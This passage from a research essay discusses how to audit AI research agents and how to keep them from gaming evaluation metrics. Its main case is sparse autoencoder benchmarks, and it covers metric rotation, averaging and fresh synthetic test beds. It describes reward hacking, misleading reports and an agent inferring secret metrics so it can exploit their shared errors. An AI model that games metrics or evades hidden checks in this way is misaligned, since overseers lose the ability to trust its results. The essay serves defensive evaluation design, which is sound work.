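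Human verdicts can also be wrong. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), people reviewed an automated audit's labels for 20 selected claims and kept 14 of them. But the reviewers could look up evidence that the audit did not have, so the six changes don't prove better judgement. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention another comparison, in which a person and an agent agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in a benchmark that had passed expert review, and the benchmark's authors later confirmed all 12.

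To measure auditors fairly, researchers also need to give them sound work to review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers reliably rejected drafts of two poor agent-written papers. There was no good paper for comparison, so the reviewers might have recognised poor quality, or they might have rejected any paper.

Even competent auditors may not have enough time. Gusev and Bernal Neira let agents work on theoretical problems for a few weeks and got material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes. They estimate that reviewing it all would take one person about 160 working days, assuming three days for each paper or programme. They did not measure the three-day figure, and they think it is more likely to be too low than too high.

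### Fluent reports

A confident, well-written report may persuade a reader that the work behind it is sound. Most of the direct evidence for this is about AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites research in which changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content changed the scores AI reviewers gave it. The closest evidence about people comes from one of the peer review trials, in which 68% of 203 reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, but that trial did not test whether good writing was the cause. Arcadia Impact's researchers had almost the opposite problem, because the agents used jargon that made their work hard to follow.

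The problem is most serious when auditors read only the report. They can instead pick a few claims and check each against the logs or the model itself. For instance, running HingeEBM on a single well-chosen input should show that its predictions don't match its printed equation.

Claims about what the results mean deserve the most attention. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an evaluation of selected reports from Kosmos, an AI research system. Experts judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined findings.

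Checking claims this way takes time. In Queen and colleagues' study, participants who had the code but no audit agent found almost nothing in an hour. An audit agent can locate the evidence faster, but the auditor then has to avoid being persuaded by the agent. One participant in the study challenged the agent's report of a numerical error by pointing to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew its claim.

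One proposal would make the reports harder to fake. The research agent would submit written instructions instead of a finished solution, and a separate agent would follow them to build the version that gets scored. If the instructions left out an important component, as HingeEBM's printout did, the score would drop. A person could learn how the solution works by reading the instructions, although they might still contain jargon that the two language models understand and the person does not.

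People can also ask whether the metric is still the right one, which agents may never do. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), human checks between runs revealed early on that the agent had become fixated on its metric, which it never questioned. In an SAE search, an auditor could compare twenty features from the current top-scoring SAE with twenty from the original, without knowing which SAE each came from. If the top-scoring SAE's features were no easier to understand, the auditor would have reason to doubt the metric, even if the agent had been honest in every run.

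## Rotating and combining metrics

An auditor who stops trusting a metric still needs some way to score the agent. Researchers can avoid depending on a single metric in several ways:

- **Combining:** every design gets a score on several metrics at once.
- **Random draws:** the evaluation code picks one or more metrics from a pool, and picks again later.
- **Replacement:** researchers retire metrics as the search goes on and bring in new ones.

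Metrics can be rotated by drawing them at random or by replacing them. No published experiment appears to test rotation on research agents. There is some evidence for combining metrics, since Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that generalised when the score covered several benchmarks but not when it covered one. Most of the other evidence comes from language-model training and panels of AI judges.

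### Averaging metrics with different errors

Suppose each of $k$ metrics reports an SAE's quality plus an error, all on the same scale. The error includes random noise, but also systematic mistakes such as a preference for large dictionaries. Let every error have variance $s^2$, and let any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum then contains $k$ terms of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ terms of $rs^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the error variance of the average:

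$$\frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}.$$

As $k$ grows, this variance approaches $rs^2$. With five metrics, it falls to $0.2s^2$ if $r=0$ but only to $0.68s^2$ if $r=0.6$, in which case adding more metrics cannot bring it below $0.6s^2$. If quality also has variance $s^2$, error accounts for half of the winner's apparent gain with a single metric, 17% with five independent metrics and 40% with five metrics at $r=0.6$.

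Dividing $k$ by $1+(k-1)r$ gives the equivalent number of independent metrics, which is about 1.5 in the last case. Panels of AI judges show similar losses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every metric overrates an SAE by 0.1, the scores are identical to correct scores for an SAE that is 0.1 better. Disagreement between metrics reveals only the errors that averaging reduces. For example, an average of sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp would have given Chanin's shuffled dictionary almost the same score as the intact one.

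Researchers therefore need an outside reference, but noise in the reference can mislead them too. If an SAE's reference score is too low by chance, all the metrics will seem to overrate that SAE. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab's two reference judges had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

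The same study used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Compared with using a single judge, averaging the five judges' scores greatly reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. But it raised the share of problems with a correct choice by only about three percentage points, to 10%, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the other methods it tried for combining the scores led to correct choices clearly more often than the plain average.

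*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a small language model based on four evaluators' average confidence that its answers were correct. Accuracy rose, then fell while the reward kept rising, as the model learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. In a separate run with one evaluator, accuracy stayed stable when the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems. Even 1% prevented most of the decline, so a few correct answers helped more than three extra evaluators.

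Karvonen and colleagues argue against merging SAEBench's metrics into one score, because the metrics have different scales and noise levels and users want different things from an SAE. Rescaling every metric to the same spread would give a metric that is mostly noise as much weight as a reliable one. Researchers could instead require an improvement on every metric, but noise makes that rule very strict. If a truly better SAE has an 80% chance of showing an improvement on each of five metrics, and the errors are independent, it will show an improvement on all five only 33% of the time.

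### Drawing metrics at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of random draws in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it was well organised. At every training step, the researchers dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward. A stronger judge not used in training graded answers to a separate set of questions.

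Without dropout, the largest model's grade on the science questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria randomly dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline. Across all models and subjects, average grades over the last 200 steps were 0 to 7 points higher with dropout.

Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have left the model about 14 points better than running either version with dropout to step 600. But only the stronger judge's scores could show when to stop, because the training judge's scores kept rising. This is a good reason to keep one trusted metric outside the rotation.

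At each step, all the answers to a question were scored on the same criteria. Otherwise, an answer could have won because its criteria were easier. An autoresearch loop has the same problem if it compares a new design's score with a record set on earlier metrics, so the evaluation code has to rescore the current best design after each draw of new metrics. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, can draw a new prompt for its AI judge at every call. It can also have the judge rank all attempts at a task together, which keeps them comparable.

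Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole. In SAEBench, the versions of sparse probing with different numbers of entries would belong in one group.

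Over many draws, a randomly chosen metric rewards the same changes as the average of the pool, but the two methods can treat a single change differently. Suppose a trick raises one of five metrics by 0.10 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. The average rises by 0.012, so a loop that uses the average keeps the trick. A loop that draws one metric at random keeps it only 20% of the time. But if the agent can resubmit the trick and get a new draw each time, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The loop should therefore keep the same draw for a whole batch of experiments.

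### A rotation procedure

A simple procedure for an SAE search could work like this:

1. **Build the pool.** Admit only metrics that have passed checks against known features and null controls, and group those that measure nearly the same thing.
2. **Choose an anchor.** Set aside one metric that stays the same throughout the project. The agent never sees its results.
3. **Draw in secret.** For each period of, say, 25 experiments, pick two groups at random and one metric from each.
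4. **Rescore the current best design.** Tell the agent only whether a new design beats it on the drawn metrics by more than their noise.
5. **Check the anchor.** At the end of the period, compare the old and new best designs on it.
6. **Retire metrics.** Remove a metric if someone finds an exploit, if most designs reach its ceiling, or if it twice shows a clear gain that the anchor does not.

The anchor could be the low-noise true-feature score on a private synthetic model, together with a causal test on a language model. A noisy anchor would lead researchers to retire good metrics. If the anchor misses half of all real gains, a valid metric that produces a real gain in each of two periods will fail the retirement rule 25% of the time.

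Rotation helps if real improvements raise most of the metrics in the pool while each exploit raises only a few. The metrics must therefore track quality and have different flaws. The time between rotations must also be long enough for the agent to find real improvements.

Even with rotation, an exploit can outlast the metric that rewarded it. If the agent adds a component that inflates one metric and doesn't affect the next, the component stays in the design. After five periods, an SAE could contain five exploits, one for each metric. To prevent this, researchers can remove the previous period's changes one at a time and keep only those that still help on the newly drawn metric, though this uses up evaluations.

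### When rotation makes a search worse

An invalid metric does more damage in a rotation than in an average. In an average of five metrics, it has a fifth of the weight, but in a rotation it is the only target for the period when it is used. TPP and SCR at top-500, for example, would reward shorter training. Even at SCR's usual top-10 setting, Chanin found that the score fell during training for two of four SAEs.

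A noisy metric wastes the period in which the agent optimises it. In Chanin's comparison of four similar SAE designs, nine of the metric settings gave a different winner for each of the three training seeds, including sparse probing with one entry and RAVEL's cause score. On those settings, an agent that trained each design once would have picked a winner that depended on the seed.

Few metrics remain after these exclusions. Three of the seven that could distinguish these designs measure reconstruction, so rotating among those three would barely change what the agent optimises.

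Valid metrics can also conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that more active entries improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores, while fewer often made the entries easier to interpret. An agent free to change the number could raise it in one period and lower it in the next without improving the SAE. Fixing the number, or testing every design at the same several levels, removes this conflict. Others may remain, since the metrics ranked Chanin's similar SAEs almost independently of one another.

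Rotation also interrupts the record of progress. If an SAE scores 0.80 on sae-probes in March and 0.71 on RAVEL in April, researchers can't tell from those two scores whether it got better or worse. Only the anchor metric can be compared across the two periods, so researchers who discover a fault in it late in the project lose their measure of progress.

### Fresh test beds

Researchers can also keep the metric and change what the agent's method has to explain. Chanin's planned suite of synthetic models would do this for SAEs. The toolkit behind SynthSAEBench lets researchers vary how strongly features are correlated, how deep their hierarchies are, how often they activate and how much their directions overlap.

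Generating new synthetic data takes little computing time. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the standard model generates 100 million samples in about five minutes on one H100, a processor for AI training, although a version with a million features would need about four hours. Training each SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes, so testing a design on ten new models of the standard size would take about three hours. Chanin needed roughly that long to train a similar SAE on a real language model.

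The new models have to differ in ways that affect the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that varying the complexity of the correlation pattern hardly changed the results, and that the same designs still did best with a deeper hierarchy. The overlap between directions and the variability of feature strengths had much larger effects. A suite that varied only the correlation pattern would look diverse but would rarely expose an SAE that an agent had fitted to the standard model.

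All these synthetic models still represent features as straight directions in activation space. If some features of language models aren't straight directions, every synthetic model is wrong in the same way, and adding more of them doesn't help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that follow curved surfaces, but say that scoring SAEs on them is difficult. They also point out that nobody knows which settings match a real language model.

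Researchers could test a circuit-explaining agent on a circuit that experts published after the agent's training data ended. The agent could not have memorised that circuit the way Claude had memorised much of the IOI circuit. But the next model may be trained on the paper, and an agent with internet access can look it up straight away, so researchers could run the test before they publish. Each new circuit still takes expert work, and the expert labels may be wrong, as Haklay and colleagues found for some older circuits.

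When researchers train a model to follow a planted rule, like the decision trees in Pando, they know the correct answer for certain. They could train more models with new, unpublished rules whenever an agent seems to have adapted to the old ones. However, a small decision tree is much simpler than most of what a language model learns.

### An agent that works out the pool

Keeping the metric secret may not work for long against a capable agent. SAEBench is public, so the agent can run every metric in it on a few standard SAEs. If it then submits those SAEs to the loop, it can probably identify the metric from the scores. Reporting only wins and losses slows this down, but three such results can distinguish up to eight metrics if noise doesn't change them.

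An agent that identifies the current metric can exploit that metric's errors until the next draw. The error variance of a single metric is $s^2$, compared with $0.68s^2$ for the average in the earlier example, so drawing one metric at a time protects less against such an agent than scoring every design on all five. If the agent knows the pool but cannot identify the current metric, its best strategy is to raise the pool's average score, so a random draw offers little more protection than averaging does.

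Averaging metrics has limits too. Suppose the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates is chosen, and the error in the averaged score has variance $v$. Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's score overstates its quality by at most about $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this bound by only 41%. But if an agent learns from earlier scores, the bound holds only if it cannot use them to predict the errors. An agent that knows all five metrics ignore the direction of dictionary entries can predict the shared error and choose a candidate that benefits from it, and may need only one attempt to get an inflated score.

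Adding a metric that does depend on those directions would close this gap. Researchers could build it privately after the agent's training data cutoff, but they would have to check it against known features before relying on it.
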